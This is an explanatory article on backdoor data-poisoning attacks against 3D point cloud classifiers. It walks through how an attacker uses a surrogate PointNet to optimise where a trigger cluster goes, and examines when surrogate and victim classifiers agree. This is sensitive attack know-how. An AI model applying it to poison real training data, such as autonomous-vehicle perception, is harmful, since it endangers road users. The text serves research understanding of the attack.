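# Choosing where a backdoor trigger goes with a surrogate model, and why surrogate and victim may draw different decision boundaries

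## Background: backdoors, point clouds and the classifiers involved

A backdoor attack corrupts a machine-learning model during training so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but outputs a label of the attacker's choosing whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. Attackers often do this by data poisoning, which means adding a few doctored examples to data that somebody else will train on. Such an attacker never sees the finished model and must design the trigger beforehand, including where it goes in the input. One way to choose the location is to train a substitute model, called a surrogate, on a small dataset of the attacker's own and use it to search for a good location. How useful the search is depends on how closely the surrogate resembles a model the attacker cannot inspect, and in particular on whether the boundaries between classes are in the same place in both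 models.

### A pedestrian with a ball

*A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with an autonomous car. The car's 3D sensor records objects on the road, and a classifier labels them. To train the classifier, its maker collects labelled scans from many donors, one of whom is the attacker. The attacker takes some scans of pedestrians, inserts a small cluster of points into each at the same location, and labels the results "car". The maker then trains the classifier as usual on all the scans. Because the classifier has to fit the mislabelled scans too, it tends to learn to associate a cluster in that location with the label "car". If a pedestrian later carries a ball that produces a similar cluster of points, the classifier outputs "car". It still labels pedestrians without a ball as pedestrians.

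In the standard vocabulary, "pedestrian" is the source class and "car" is the target class. The trigger location is the coordinate around which the inserted points lie, and the local geometry is their arrangement around it.

Two numbers measure the result. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of source-class test inputs with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class. If the classifier labels 90 of 100 ball-carrying pedestrians as cars, the ASR is 90%. A ball-carrying pedestrian labeled as a cyclist does not count toward the ASR, because the attacker's target class is "car". Clean accuracy (ACC) is the classifier's accuracy on test inputs of all classes without the trigger. The attacker wants ACC to stay the same, since a trainer who checks the model on held-out data would notice a drop.

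Backdoors were described in image classifiers before they were applied to 3D data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described image classifiers that have state-of-the-art accuracy on the user's own data but misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses. Their attacker is a contractor the user hired to train the model. An attacker who only contributes data is in a much weaker position, because they can influence the model only through the examples they supply.

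### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack alters a test input until an already trained model mislabels it, without interfering with training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, therefore places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at deployment. However, a backdoor attacker must also change the test input, because the backdoor has no effect without the trigger ball. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

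Evasion and backdoor attacks differ in how the altered input comes to work. An evasion attack has to exploit whatever the model learned from clean data. The attacks on 3D classifiers that Xiang and colleagues review compute a separate alteration for each test input, using full knowledge of the victim's architecture and parameters. A backdoor attacker uses one common trigger and has had a chance to teach the model to respond to it. Evasion attackers who lack access to the victim also use surrogates and hope for transfer, meaning that an attack designed on one model also succeeds on another. But they cannot use training to remove a mismatch between the two models.

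### Point clouds and PointNet

A point cloud is a set of points, each with an x, y and z coordinate. Laser scanners produce point clouds directly, and people can also make them by sampling points from the surface of a computer-drawn object. Unlike the pixels of an image, the points have no order and do not lie on a grid. The same n points can be listed in n! orders, and a classifier should give the same answer for all of them.

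PointNet, the network that Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, introduced, meets this requirement with a very simple design. At its core it computes

f(X) = γ( max h(xᵢ) ),

where the maximum runs over all points xᵢ of the cloud X. The function h is a small neural network that turns the three coordinates of one point into K numbers, the point's features, and it uses the same weights for every point. Max pooling then goes through the K features one at a time and keeps the largest value that any point in the cloud attains. Since the largest member of a set does not depend on the order of listing, the order drops out. The remaining layers, γ, turn the K surviving numbers into a score for each class, and a standard function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. K was 1,024 in the networks that Qi and colleagues used to compare designs. In that comparison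 max pooling reached 87.1% accuracy on a benchmark of 40 object classes, against 83.8% for averaging the features.

Max pooling throws most of the cloud away. To see how, take a cloud of five points and a toy network with K = 3, and suppose that the three features are simply the three coordinates. (A trained network learns its features, and they are a good deal less tidy.)

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
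|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | **0.8** | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.3 | **0.6** |
| E | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Max pooling outputs (0.9, 0.8, 0.6), taking 0.9 from point A, 0.8 from B and 0.6 from D, so these three are the critical points of the cloud. Deleting C and E does not change the output. A sixth point inserted at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has no effect, because on each feature some existing point has a higher value. If it is inserted at (0.5, 0.5, 1.0) instead, it raises the third value from 0.6 to 1.0 and replaces D as a critical point. An inserted point can influence a network of this form only if it exceeds every existing point on at least one feature, which depends on where it lies.

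Qi and colleagues proved in general that every cloud has a critical set of at most K points, and that the output stays the same for any cloud that contains this set and adds only points whose features do not exceed the maxima. In the toy example, added points leave the output unchanged if they are at most 0.9 on the first axis, 0.8 on the second and 0.6 on the third. The theorem concerns the formula above. The full PointNet also has two small alignment networks, omitted from the toy example, that bring the cloud and its features into a standard position. When Qi and colleagues deleted half the points, PointNet's accuracy fell by only 2.4% or 3.8%, depending on how they selected the points.

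That robustness holds for accidental damage, but *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) reports that PointNets remain vulnerable to deliberate changes, including attacks aimed at the critical points. A backdoor trigger also acts through the critical points. Xiang and colleagues studied PointNets trained on poisoned data and found some of the inserted points among the critical points in every example cloud they examined.

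The experiments also use two later architectures, PointNet++ and DGCNN. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies a small PointNet to many overlapping neighbourhoods, then to groups of neighbourhoods, and so on up to the whole cloud. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) proposed DGCNN, which computes features for pairs of a point and one of its nearest neighbours, and finds the neighbours again at every layer. In both networks a point's contribution depends on the points around it, whereas the core of PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling.

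### Posteriors and decision boundaries

The posterior of a class is the probability that a classifier assigns to it given an input, written p(t|X) for the target class t and the input X. The classifier labels each input with the class that has the highest posterior, and a decision boundary is the set of inputs where that label changes. With two classes, the label changes at a posterior of one half, but with 40 classes, a class can have the highest posterior at a much lower value.

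A cloud of 2,048 points has 6,144 coordinates, so nobody can draw the boundary of a real point-cloud classifier. On a line it is easy. Let x run from 0, a typical input of the source class, to 1, a typical input of the target class, and let two classifiers give the target class the posteriors

p₁(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.4))) and p₂(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.6))).

Both curves have the same S shape, with one slightly to the right of the other. Both posteriors are below 0.01 at x = 0.1 and above 0.99 at x = 0.9, so the classifiers agree almost perfectly on typical inputs. At x = 0.5, however, p₁ is 0.88 and p₂ is 0.12. The boundaries lie at 0.4 and 0.6, and any input between these values gets opposite labels from the two classifiers. If the test data contain no such inputs, both classifiers have the same accuracy and the difference won't show up in ordinary testing. An input made by adding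 points to a source-class cloud is not typical of either class and can easily fall between the boundaries.

### The surrogate, the clean victim and the poisoned victim

Describing the attack requires three classifiers. The attacker trains the surrogate on their own small, clean dataset. The clean victim is the classifier the trainer would have obtained from the honest data alone. The poisoned victim is the classifier the trainer actually obtains from the honest data and the attacker's samples together.

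Xiang and colleagues use "the victim classifier" for both the clean victim and the poisoned victim, adding a remark about the training set where it matters. When they argue that a surrogate is informative, they compare it with the clean victim. Both have learned from clean data of the same kind, so both will probably give typical target-class clouds a high posterior for the target class and typical source-class clouds a low one, although there is "no guarantee" that the boundaries between the classes coincide. But they measure attack success rate (ASR) on the poisoned victim, whose boundary the attacker's samples have helped to shape. The attack can therefore still succeed when the surrogate's boundary differs from the clean victim's, and a high ASR does not show that those two boundaries were ever alike.

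A real attack never produces a clean victim, but an experimenter can train one for comparison. It provides the benchmark for clean accuracy and helps show whether a misclassification comes from a learned backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) trained an unpoisoned classifier beside each of nine poisoned ones. They point out that for some source classes, adding a single point at a certain location close to most of the clouds pushes most of them into one common wrong class, even if the training data is unpoisoned. They call this an "intrinsic backdoor" and suspect that it arises where two classes resemble each other. A misclassified cloud with a trigger in it is therefore weak evidence of a learned backdoor until we know how often the clean victim makes the same mistake.

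### What the attacker knows and can do

Xiang and colleagues state four assumptions about the attacker:

1. The attacker has no access to the training process and does not know the victim's architecture, loss function or other training settings.
2. The attacker has no access to the clean data that the trainer has collected from other sources.
3. The attacker can collect data independently, and these data come from the same distribution as the trainer's clean data.
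4. The attacker can contribute samples to the victim's training set.

The argument for using a surrogate depends most on the shared distribution, which is the only reason given for expecting the surrogate and the clean victim to resemble each other. Access to data from that distribution also gives the attacker real knowledge about the victim. NIST lists access to identically distributed data among the common assumptions of "gray-box" attacks, which lie between full knowledge of a system and almost none. The attack also implicitly requires that the trainer accept the labels that come with the donated samples, and that somebody be able to place the trigger in the scene, or in the data, when the classifier is in use.

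### ModelNet40 and KITTI

One of the two datasets used in the experiments is ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-drawn models of objects such as chairs, vases and airplanes, in 40 categories. It is a subset of ModelNet. According to *3D ShapeNets* (2014), ModelNet's makers downloaded the models from online collections, had paid workers check the category labels and then went through the models by hand. Xiang and colleagues represent each object by 2,048 points.

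KITTI is a dataset of real street scenes that Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded from a station wagon in and around Karlsruhe and described in *Vision meets Robotics*. The car's rotating laser scanner captured about 120,000 points per scan, and the team marked cars, pedestrians and other moving objects with 3D boxes. Xiang and colleagues cut out the points inside each box and merged the labels into two classes of equal size, "vehicle" (cars, vans and trucks) and "human" (pedestrians and cyclists). They discarded objects with fewer than 256 points and kept 256 points from each of the rest.

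They then divided each dataset between the attacker and the trainer and set some clouds aside for testing:

| | ModelNet40 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's training data | 1,000 clouds | 200 clouds |
| Clean victim's training data | 8,843 clouds | 1,800 clouds |
| Poisoned victim's training data | the same 8,843 plus 15 poisoned | the same 1,800 plus 30 poisoned |
| Test data | 2,468 clouds | 662 clouds |

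The surrogate thus learns from about a ninth as much data as the victim, with an average of 25 clouds per class for ModelNet40 and 100 for KITTI. Both parties take their data from the same benchmark, so the data is practically guaranteed to share a distribution. A donor who scanned other streets with another sensor could not count on this.

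## How the surrogate is used to choose a location

### The trigger as a location plus offsets

To put a trigger V into a cloud X, the attacker simply adds its points to those already there:

m(X; V) = X ∪ V, where V = {u₁ + c, u₂ + c, …, uₙ′ + c}.

The coordinate c is the trigger location. The offsets U = {u₁, …, uₙ′} are the local geometry, where n′ is the number of inserted points (32 in the main experiments). The cluster's position depends only on c and its shape only on U, so each can be changed separately.

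Xiang and colleagues also considered deleting or shifting existing points. Both depend on which points a cloud has, so it is hard to apply the same deletion or shift to every cloud, whereas an inserted cluster can be nearly the same in all of them.

The offsets may vary a little from cloud to cloud, because a sensor never records a ball as exactly the same points twice. Xiang and colleagues tried four shapes: a regular grid of points on a sphere, random points on a sphere, random points inside a ball, and random points on half a sphere. For each pair of source and target classes, they used the same location c for all four shapes.

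A fixed coordinate falls on the same part of every chair only if all the chairs face the same way and share a coordinate frame. Point-cloud classifiers usually receive clouds that are already aligned and centred on the origin, and the attack relies on this. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018), which describes evasion attacks on ModelNet40, scales each object to fit a ball of radius 1. At that scale, a trigger with the radius of 0.04 that Xiang and colleagues chose for the regular grid is 4% as wide as the ball.

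### What makes a location good

Xiang and colleagues set two criteria for the location c. The victim should learn to associate the inserted points with the target class, and the points should be close to the object, because a classifier in a car receives only the points inside a box around each object.

The attacker can measure closeness on their own clouds, but they cannot measure how well the victim will learn without training it. Instead, they measure how much a point inserted at c raises the surrogate's posterior for the target class. The optimisation therefore assumes that a chair the classifier already scores as slightly more like a toilet should be easier to learn as a "toilet" than one that looks nothing like a toilet (chair to toilet is one of the class pairs in the experiments). This assumption is an intuition about training.

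The problem is then to find the c that solves

minimise (1/|Dₛ|) Σ d(c, X)

subject to (1/|Dₛ|) Σ p(t | X ∪ {c}, Φ) ≥ ε₀ + ε,

where both sums run over the clouds X in Dₛ. The symbols mean the following:

- Dₛ is the set of source-class clouds in the attacker's small dataset, and |Dₛ| is how many there are.
- d(c, X) is the distance from c to the nearest point of X.
- Φ stands for the parameters of the trained surrogate, which stay fixed during the search.
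- p(t | X ∪ {c}, Φ) is the surrogate's posterior for the target class t after one point has joined the cloud at c.
- ε₀ is the mean of the same posterior before anything is inserted, (1/|Dₛ|) Σ p(t | X, Φ).
- ε is the rise in that mean which the attacker demands.

The attacker considers only locations that raise the surrogate's mean target posterior by at least ε, and looks for the one closest, on average, to the source-class objects. Only the three coordinates of c are unknown.

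The starting value ε₀ is usually close to zero because the search measures the rise on the clouds in Dₛ, which the surrogate was trained on with their correct labels. A network trained on so few examples overfits them, so it assigns its training chairs to "chair" with more confidence than it would new ones. The low ε₀ therefore has little to do with how different the two classes are.

Xiang and colleagues set ε to 0.02, a rise of two percentage points, in the main experiments. They chose a small value because of the distance criterion. A small perturbation common to a whole group of images can be enough to make a classifier mislabel the group, but they warn that with point clouds even a moderately large ε may leave only locations far from the object. In their tests, a larger ε generally gave a higher attack success rate, but it also moved the trigger away from the object.

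### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the surrogate gives the attacker's chairs a mean "toilet" posterior of ε₀ = 0.003, and there are only three candidate locations. All the numbers here are invented. With ε = 0.02, the threshold is 0.023.

| Location | Mean distance to the chairs | Mean target posterior | Reaches 0.023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.008 | No |
| B | 0.12 | 0.031 | Yes |
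| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |

A is closest but fails the constraint. B and C both satisfy it, and B is chosen because it is closer. C's posterior is more than six times as high, but exceeding the threshold by a larger margin doesn't affect the choice.

However, the choice depends on ε, the minimum rise in the mean posterior that the attacker requires. Locations A, B and C raise the mean posterior by 0.005, 0.028 and 0.197. If ε were 0.004, A would be chosen. If it were 0.1, only C would qualify, and if it were 0.3, no location would.

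### How the search trades distance against posterior

In reality c can be anywhere in space, so the attacker cannot list the candidates. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves c a small step in the direction that most reduces some function. The function has to combine the distance with the constraint, and Xiang and colleagues use

J(c, λ) = (1/|Dₛ|) Σ [ λ · d(c, X) − log p(t | X ∪ {c}, Φ) ].

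Xiang and colleagues call J the Lagrangian of the problem, the standard way to build a constraint into the quantity to be minimised. An ordinary Lagrangian would be the mean distance plus a multiplier μ times the shortfall in the mean posterior. If we divide this by μ, write λ for 1/μ and drop the constant threshold, we get λ times the mean distance minus the mean posterior. J differs slightly because it replaces the posterior with its logarithm, which they say makes the function smoother. It is therefore better thought of as a penalised form of the problem, with λ as the weight on distance. When λ is small, minimising J means raising the posterior almost regardless of distance, and when λ is large it means staying close to the object.

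The threshold affects the search through a rule for changing λ and does not appear in J itself. After every step, the search computes the plain mean posterior, without the logarithm, and compares it with ε₀ + ε. If the location passes, the search multiplies λ by 1.5, which gives distance more weight and draws c towards the object. It also records the location if it is the closest to have passed so far. If the location fails, the search divides λ by 1.5, which gives the posterior more relative weight. The search therefore tends to move back and forth across the threshold. After at most 3,000 steps, it returns the closest location that passed.

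The toy example shows the effect of λ. If every chair has the mean posterior listed in the table, J is lowest at C when λ is below about 10.4, at B between 10.4 and 19.3, and at A above that. The search starts with λ at 0.00001, so it begins at C. C passes, so λ grows. After 35 increases, λ is 14.6 and B has the lowest J. B passes too, and the next increase takes λ to 21.9 and the search to A. A fails, λ drops back to 14.6, and the search then alternates between A and B. The closest location that passed is B, the same answer as before. A real search moves c gradually and cannot jump between candidates, but λ has the same role.

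Gradient descent can also get stuck at a location where every small step makes J worse, even though a much better location exists elsewhere. With PointNet, which Xiang and colleagues used as the surrogate on both datasets, small movements of c leave the posterior unchanged when the inserted point does not exceed all the existing points on any feature. The slope of the posterior term is then zero for that cloud. If this happens for every cloud at once, only the distance guides the search.

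For this reason, Xiang and colleagues repeat the search from several random starting points, drawn from a standard normal distribution around the origin, and keep the best result. If the objects fit in a ball of radius 1, about four in five searches start outside that ball, away from the object. The main experiments used 10 starts per class pair as a compromise between quality and computing time, while a separate study of ε used 500 for each value of ε. Even 500 starts do not guarantee the best location, and with 10 the chosen c may be somewhat farther from the object than necessary.

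### What a rise of 0.02 does and does not require

A mean posterior of 0.023 does not imply any misclassification. With 40 classes, the highest posterior is at least 1/40, or 0.025, because the posteriors sum to one. The surrogate therefore cannot classify a chair as a toilet if its "toilet" posterior is 0.023. On KITTI, which has two classes, the posterior would have to reach 0.5. A location can satisfy the constraint even if the surrogate still labels all the attacker's chairs correctly with the point inserted.

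So the search looks for a place where the target posterior starts to rise, which can happen well inside the region that the surrogate assigns to the source class. The average source-class cloud does not have to cross the surrogate's decision boundary there.

The constraint applies to a mean, though, and very few clouds can be enough to raise it. The number needed depends on how many source-class clouds the attacker has. ModelNet40's classes range from 84 to 989 objects, according to *Enhancing 3D Point Cloud Classification with ModelNet-R and Point-SkipNet* (2025). *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* lists chair among the ten largest. If chair is the class with 989 objects and 100 of them are in the test set, a random draw of 1,000 clouds from the 9,843 in the training set would contain about 90 chairs.

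To raise the mean over 90 chairs by 0.02, the posteriors have to rise by 1.8 in total. Two chairs that go from 0.003 to nearly 1 contribute almost 2.0, which is enough even if the other 88 do not change. Two clouds would also be enough for the other large source classes in the experiments. *Persistence B-Spline Grids* (2019) reports 680 sofas and 625 airplanes in ModelNet40, which would give the attacker between 50 and 70 of each, depending on whether those counts include test objects. In a class with fewer than 50 clouds, one is enough, and with 25, the average for the attacker's dataset, its posterior only has to reach about one half. KITTI has about 100 clouds per class, so the attacker needs three.

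The attacker would learn little about chairs in general from a location that satisfies the constraint in this way. It might depend on two oddly shaped chairs, or on two that the surrogate has fitted badly. The attacker would probably not poison either of them. The main experiments on ModelNet40 poison 15 clouds, and an attacker who picks 15 of the 90 chairs at random has a 69% chance of picking neither.

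### How far the logarithm helps

The logarithm in J works against this outcome, because it rewards a given rise far more when the posterior is low. Raising a posterior from 0.003 to 0.004 reduces −log p by 0.29, whereas raising it from 0.500 to 0.501 reduces it by only 0.002. Here are two ways of reaching about the same mean with 90 chairs, again with invented posteriors and natural logarithms:

| | Mean posterior | Mean of −log p |
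|---|---|---|
| No point inserted, all 90 chairs at 0.003 | 0.003 | 5.81 |
| All 90 chairs rise to 0.025 | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| Two chairs rise to 1, and 88 stay at 0.003 | 0.025 | 5.68 |

The constraint does not distinguish between the last two rows. The broad rise contributes 2.12 to J and the two flipped chairs contribute 0.13, so at equal distance J steers the search much more strongly towards a location that affects many chairs a little than towards one that flips two.

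But the logarithm affects only the path of the search. The test that decides whether a location passes uses the plain mean, as does the original problem. If the search finds a location that flips two chairs and is closer to the object than any other that has passed, it records that location as the best. Increasing λ can even lead the search to such a location. Suppose the two-chair location is 0.1 closer than the one that affects every chair. Its logarithmic term is worse by 1.99, so the two-chair location has the lower J once λ exceeds about 20.

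The logarithm can also reward changes too small to matter for the constraint. If a point raises every chair's posterior from one in a million to one in ten thousand, −log p falls by 4.6, more than twice the gain from the broad rise in the table, but the mean posterior is still only 0.0001. An over-fitted surrogate may well give its training clouds posteriors this small, and the search then has to continue until the plain mean rises too.

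Xiang and colleagues do not report how the rise in the posterior is distributed over the source-class clouds, so their locations may affect most clouds or only a few. An attacker could check this, since the search already computes each cloud's posterior to take the mean. Replacing the mean with the median in the constraint would rule out the two-chair solution, because at least half the clouds would then have to reach the threshold. It would probably also move the chosen location farther from the object.

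### One point in place of 32

The search inserts a single point at c, while the attack inserts 32 points around c. With the spherical shapes, c is the empty centre of the sphere, so none of the 32 points is there. The posterior in the constraint is therefore not the posterior of a cloud containing the trigger, even on the surrogate.

This matters more the faster the surrogate's features change across the width of the cluster. If they hardly change, all 32 points have nearly the same features as a point at c, so max pooling gives nearly the same result for the cluster as for the single point. If they change more, the cluster can have an effect where the single point has none. In the five-point cloud used earlier to explain max pooling, the largest value of the third feature was 0.6. A point inserted at (0.5, 0.5, 0.58) has a smaller value, so it changes nothing, but a cluster of radius 0.04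 around the same location can include a point at (0.5, 0.5, 0.61), which becomes a critical point.

PointNet's core formula takes a maximum over points, so a whole cluster gives pooled features at least as large as those from any one of its points. The cluster does not necessarily raise the target posterior further, because the layers after the pooling can respond to a larger feature by raising the posterior of "toilet", "chair" or some other class. A location may therefore pass the test with one point and fail it with 32, or fail with one and pass with 32.

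The approximation would be harder to defend if the surrogate were PointNet++ or DGCNN. Their features depend on neighbouring points, so an isolated point and a dense cluster have different features from the start.

Xiang and colleagues mention that the attacker could insert the actual cluster during the search, using a simple local geometry. This would remove the discrepancy on the surrogate, but it would tie the location to one shape, whereas the one-point version gives a single location for all four. It would also not reproduce what the victim receives. In the ModelNet40 experiments, the surrogate works with all 2,048 points of each cloud, but the trainer randomly keeps 1,024 before classifying it, so on average only about 16 of the 32 inserted points remain, and a different 16 each time.

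## What it means for surrogate and victim to agree

The search uses only the surrogate's posteriors, so the location it finds is useful only if a classifier trained on the victim's clean data would respond similarly to inserted points. Xiang and colleagues give a short argument for expecting this, but warn that the surrogate and victim may draw different decision boundaries.

### The argument from a shared distribution

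The argument goes as follows:

1. The attacker's data and the trainer's clean data come from the same distribution.
2. Each classifier uses its data to estimate the same quantity, the probability of each class given the input.
3. Both classifiers will therefore probably give a typical target-class cloud a high target posterior and a typical source-class cloud a low one.

Xiang and colleagues' conclusion depends on a step they leave implicit. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the posterior of the correct class falls. If 70% of the clouds with a certain shape are night stands and 30% are tables, the average loss is lowest when the posterior for "night stand" is 0.7. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, both classifiers' posteriors would match these frequencies. Their data is limited, and the surrogate has only 1,000 clouds on ModelNet40,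 but an ordinary chair resembles many other chairs in both datasets, so it is reasonable to expect the two classifiers to agree on it.

Xiang and colleagues also claim more broadly that the whole "landscape" of the target posterior will likely be similar for surrogate and victim, but their premises don't support a claim that broad. The landscape covers every possible input, including chairs with a cluster of points floating beside them. Clean data contain practically no such chairs, so neither classifier has a class frequency to estimate, and the posterior depends on how each network extrapolates. The same is true of point clouds halfway between a chair and a toilet, so training on the same distribution does not give the two classifiers the same boundary.

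A difference between the objects themselves could still make the two classifiers agree on clouds with an inserted point. If toilets usually have points in some region where chairs have none, any classifier that has learned to tell the two apart may treat a point there as evidence for "toilet". This is plausible and fits the stated aim of pushing source-class clouds towards typical target-class ones, but it is a further assumption about what both networks learn and does not follow from the shared distribution.

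### Four kinds of agreement

Two classifiers can agree in at least four ways.

Label agreement means that the surrogate and victim give the same labels to typical inputs. It is weak evidence that they respond alike to inserted points. Suppose both classifiers label every ordinary chair and toilet correctly. Inserting a point at location A raises the surrogate's mean "toilet" posterior for chairs to 0.03, and inserting one at B raises it to 0.01. In the clean victim these values are reversed, and no test on ordinary chairs would reveal the difference.

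The surrogate and the victim agree on ranking when they put the candidate locations in the same order, according to how far an inserted point raises the target posterior. They can do this and still have different decision boundaries. For a pedestrian from KITTI, with "human" and "vehicle" as the only classes, a point at A, B or C might give a "vehicle" posterior of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 in the surrogate and 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3 in the clean victim. The order is the same, but a point at C changes the predicted label only in the surrogate.

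The surrogate and victim agree on a decision boundary when their predicted labels change at the same inputs. Their probabilities can still differ. Halving all of a network's class scores before the softmax changes no labels, because the largest score stays the largest, but it makes the probabilities less extreme. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the higher probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88.

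Probability agreement means that the surrogate and victim assign the same posterior probabilities to every input. It implies the other three kinds of agreement, but it is much too strict to expect of two separately trained networks.

Even if the surrogate and victim have the same decision boundary, they may rank trigger locations differently. Suppose a point at A gives the pedestrian a "vehicle" posterior of 0.1 in the surrogate and 0.3 in the clean victim, while a point at B gives 0.3 and 0.1. All four values are below one half, so both classifiers still output "human", and their boundaries may coincide exactly, but they rank the two locations in opposite orders. Because the required rise is only 0.02, the search can stay entirely on the "human" side of the boundary, so the lack of a guarantee that the boundaries agree is not in itself a serious problem. The search would have a serious problem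 without a guarantee that the rankings agree, which the argument from a shared distribution does not provide.

### A surrogate with its boundary in the wrong place

A thought experiment shows to what extent ranking agreement is enough. It uses the two S-shaped posteriors from the earlier explanation of decision boundaries. Both curves rise in the same direction, but the surrogate's boundary is at 0.4 and the clean victim's is at 0.6. Every chair starts at x = 0.1, and a point at location A, B or C moves it to 0.12, 0.22 or 0.30, respectively. A is the closest location to the chairs and C is the farthest.

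| Inserted point | Chair moves to | Surrogate's target posterior | Clean victim's target posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| At A | 0.12 | 0.0037 | 0.00007 |
| At B | 0.22 | 0.027 | 0.0005 |
| At C | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.0025 |

With ε = 0.02, the surrogate's threshold is 0.0225. B and C pass, and the search picks B because it is closer. If the attacker could run the same search on the clean victim, no location would pass, since even C raises the posterior by less than 0.003. But with ε = 0.0003, B and C would pass on the clean victim, A would fail, and the search would again pick B.

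Whenever the surrogate and the clean victim rank the locations identically, any threshold on the surrogate has a matching threshold on the clean victim that admits the same locations. Distance to the object does not depend on the classifier, so the closest admitted location is also the same. The attacker does not need to know the clean victim's threshold. The rankings need not match completely either, because the search uses them only to separate locations that pass from those that fail. Swapping B and C, for example, would not change the result.

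The example favors the surrogate in one respect, because all its chairs respond equally. The constraint uses a mean over clouds, and a shifted boundary can reverse the order of two means. Suppose location D moves all of ten chairs to 0.38, while E moves three of them to 0.70 and leaves the other seven at 0.10. The surrogate's mean posterior is 0.40 for D and 0.30 for E, while the clean victim's is 0.01 for D and 0.26 for E. The chairs at D are just short of the surrogate's boundary and well short of the clean victim's, but the three chairs that E moves are past both. Both classifiers would rank D and E in the same order if the median chair were used instead. A surrogate with a misplaced boundary is therefore a good guide to locations that affect most clouds about equally, but is less reliable where a few clouds account for most of the rise.

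### How often two classifiers must disagree

Label agreement is the easiest kind to measure, and two error rates are enough to put limits on it. Let eₛ be the surrogate's error rate, eᵥ the clean victim's, and D the share of inputs to which they give different labels. Then

|eₛ − eᵥ| ≤ D ≤ eₛ + eᵥ.

The upper limit holds because at least one classifier is wrong whenever the two disagree. The lower limit holds because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* (2025) treats D as a distance between classifiers, so a classifier's error rate is its distance from the true labelling, and both limits follow from the triangle inequality.

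The clean victim, a PointNet that Xiang and colleagues trained on ModelNet40, has an error rate of 11.5%. Suppose the surrogate's error rate were 25%, a figure invented for illustration. The two models would then disagree on between 13.5% and 36.5% of clean inputs, or between 333 and 901 of the 2,468 test clouds. Disagreement is lowest if the surrogate makes every mistake the victim makes, and highest if the two never misclassify the same cloud. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be wrong on 30.8% of the clouds.

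In practice, models' errors tend to coincide, which pushes disagreement towards the minimum. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examined two detectors with error rates of 19.3% and 19.7% on 82,332 cases. Both were wrong on 13.4% of the cases, compared with 3.8% if their errors had been independent. Exactly one was wrong on 12.2%, compared with about 31% under independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models agree more often when both are wrong if they share a base architecture, are similar in size, or are both accurate. If point-cloud classifiers behave similarly, a PointNet surrogate should share more errors with a PointNet victim than with a DGCNN victim.

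The error rates are averages over clean clouds, so they don't limit how often the surrogate and victim disagree on clouds with inserted points. On KITTI, the clean PointNet has an error rate of 0.5%. If a surrogate had an error rate of 2%, the two would have to agree on at least 97.5% of clean inputs, but they could still respond completely differently to a ball beside a pedestrian.

The inequality holds for any set of inputs, including chairs with the trigger, provided that both error rates come from that set. The attacker can measure only the surrogate's error rate. If the surrogate labels every triggered chair correctly, eₛ is 0 and the inequality reduces to D = eᵥ, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. Even perfect label agreement on triggered chairs would not show that the two models agree on which locations meet the constraint, because a location can meet it without changing any label.

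### Disagreement as an estimate of error

The limits leave a wide range, but for networks trained in the same way the actual figure is surprisingly predictable. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets of equal size disagree about as often as either of them is wrong. With two equal error rates of e, the limits allow anything from 0 to 2e. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found almost the same result when both networks learned from one dataset and differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the examples. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and averaged over 100 networks:

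| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Two networks trained on the same data in different orders still labelled three in ten images differently. Measuring this disagreement doesn't require the correct labels, so it can be used to estimate test error on unlabelled data.

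Jiang and colleagues explain the result by calibration. Suppose we train the same network many times and collect 100 pictures of cats and dogs, each labeled "cat" by 70% of the runs. The runs are calibrated if 70 of these pictures are cats, and if the same holds for every other percentage and class. Two runs chosen at random disagree on such a picture with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A single random run is wrong, on average, on 30% of the 70 cats and 70% of the 30 dogs, which is also 42 of the 100 pictures. Jiang and colleagues prove that expected disagreement equals expected error whenever the runs are calibrated in this way. They also prove that a weaker condition, which averages over the classes, is enough, and that the gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed the calibration error.

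Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the condition is so strong that the result follows almost immediately. In their reformulation, the disagreement rate is the error that the collection of runs predicts for itself, so the theorem reduces to the claim that a model has the error it predicts if it predicts its error correctly. They also found that calibration worsens as networks disagree more, and pointed out that checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this last point. The CIFAR-10 measurements remain valid, but they don't justify using the same estimate on unfamiliar data.

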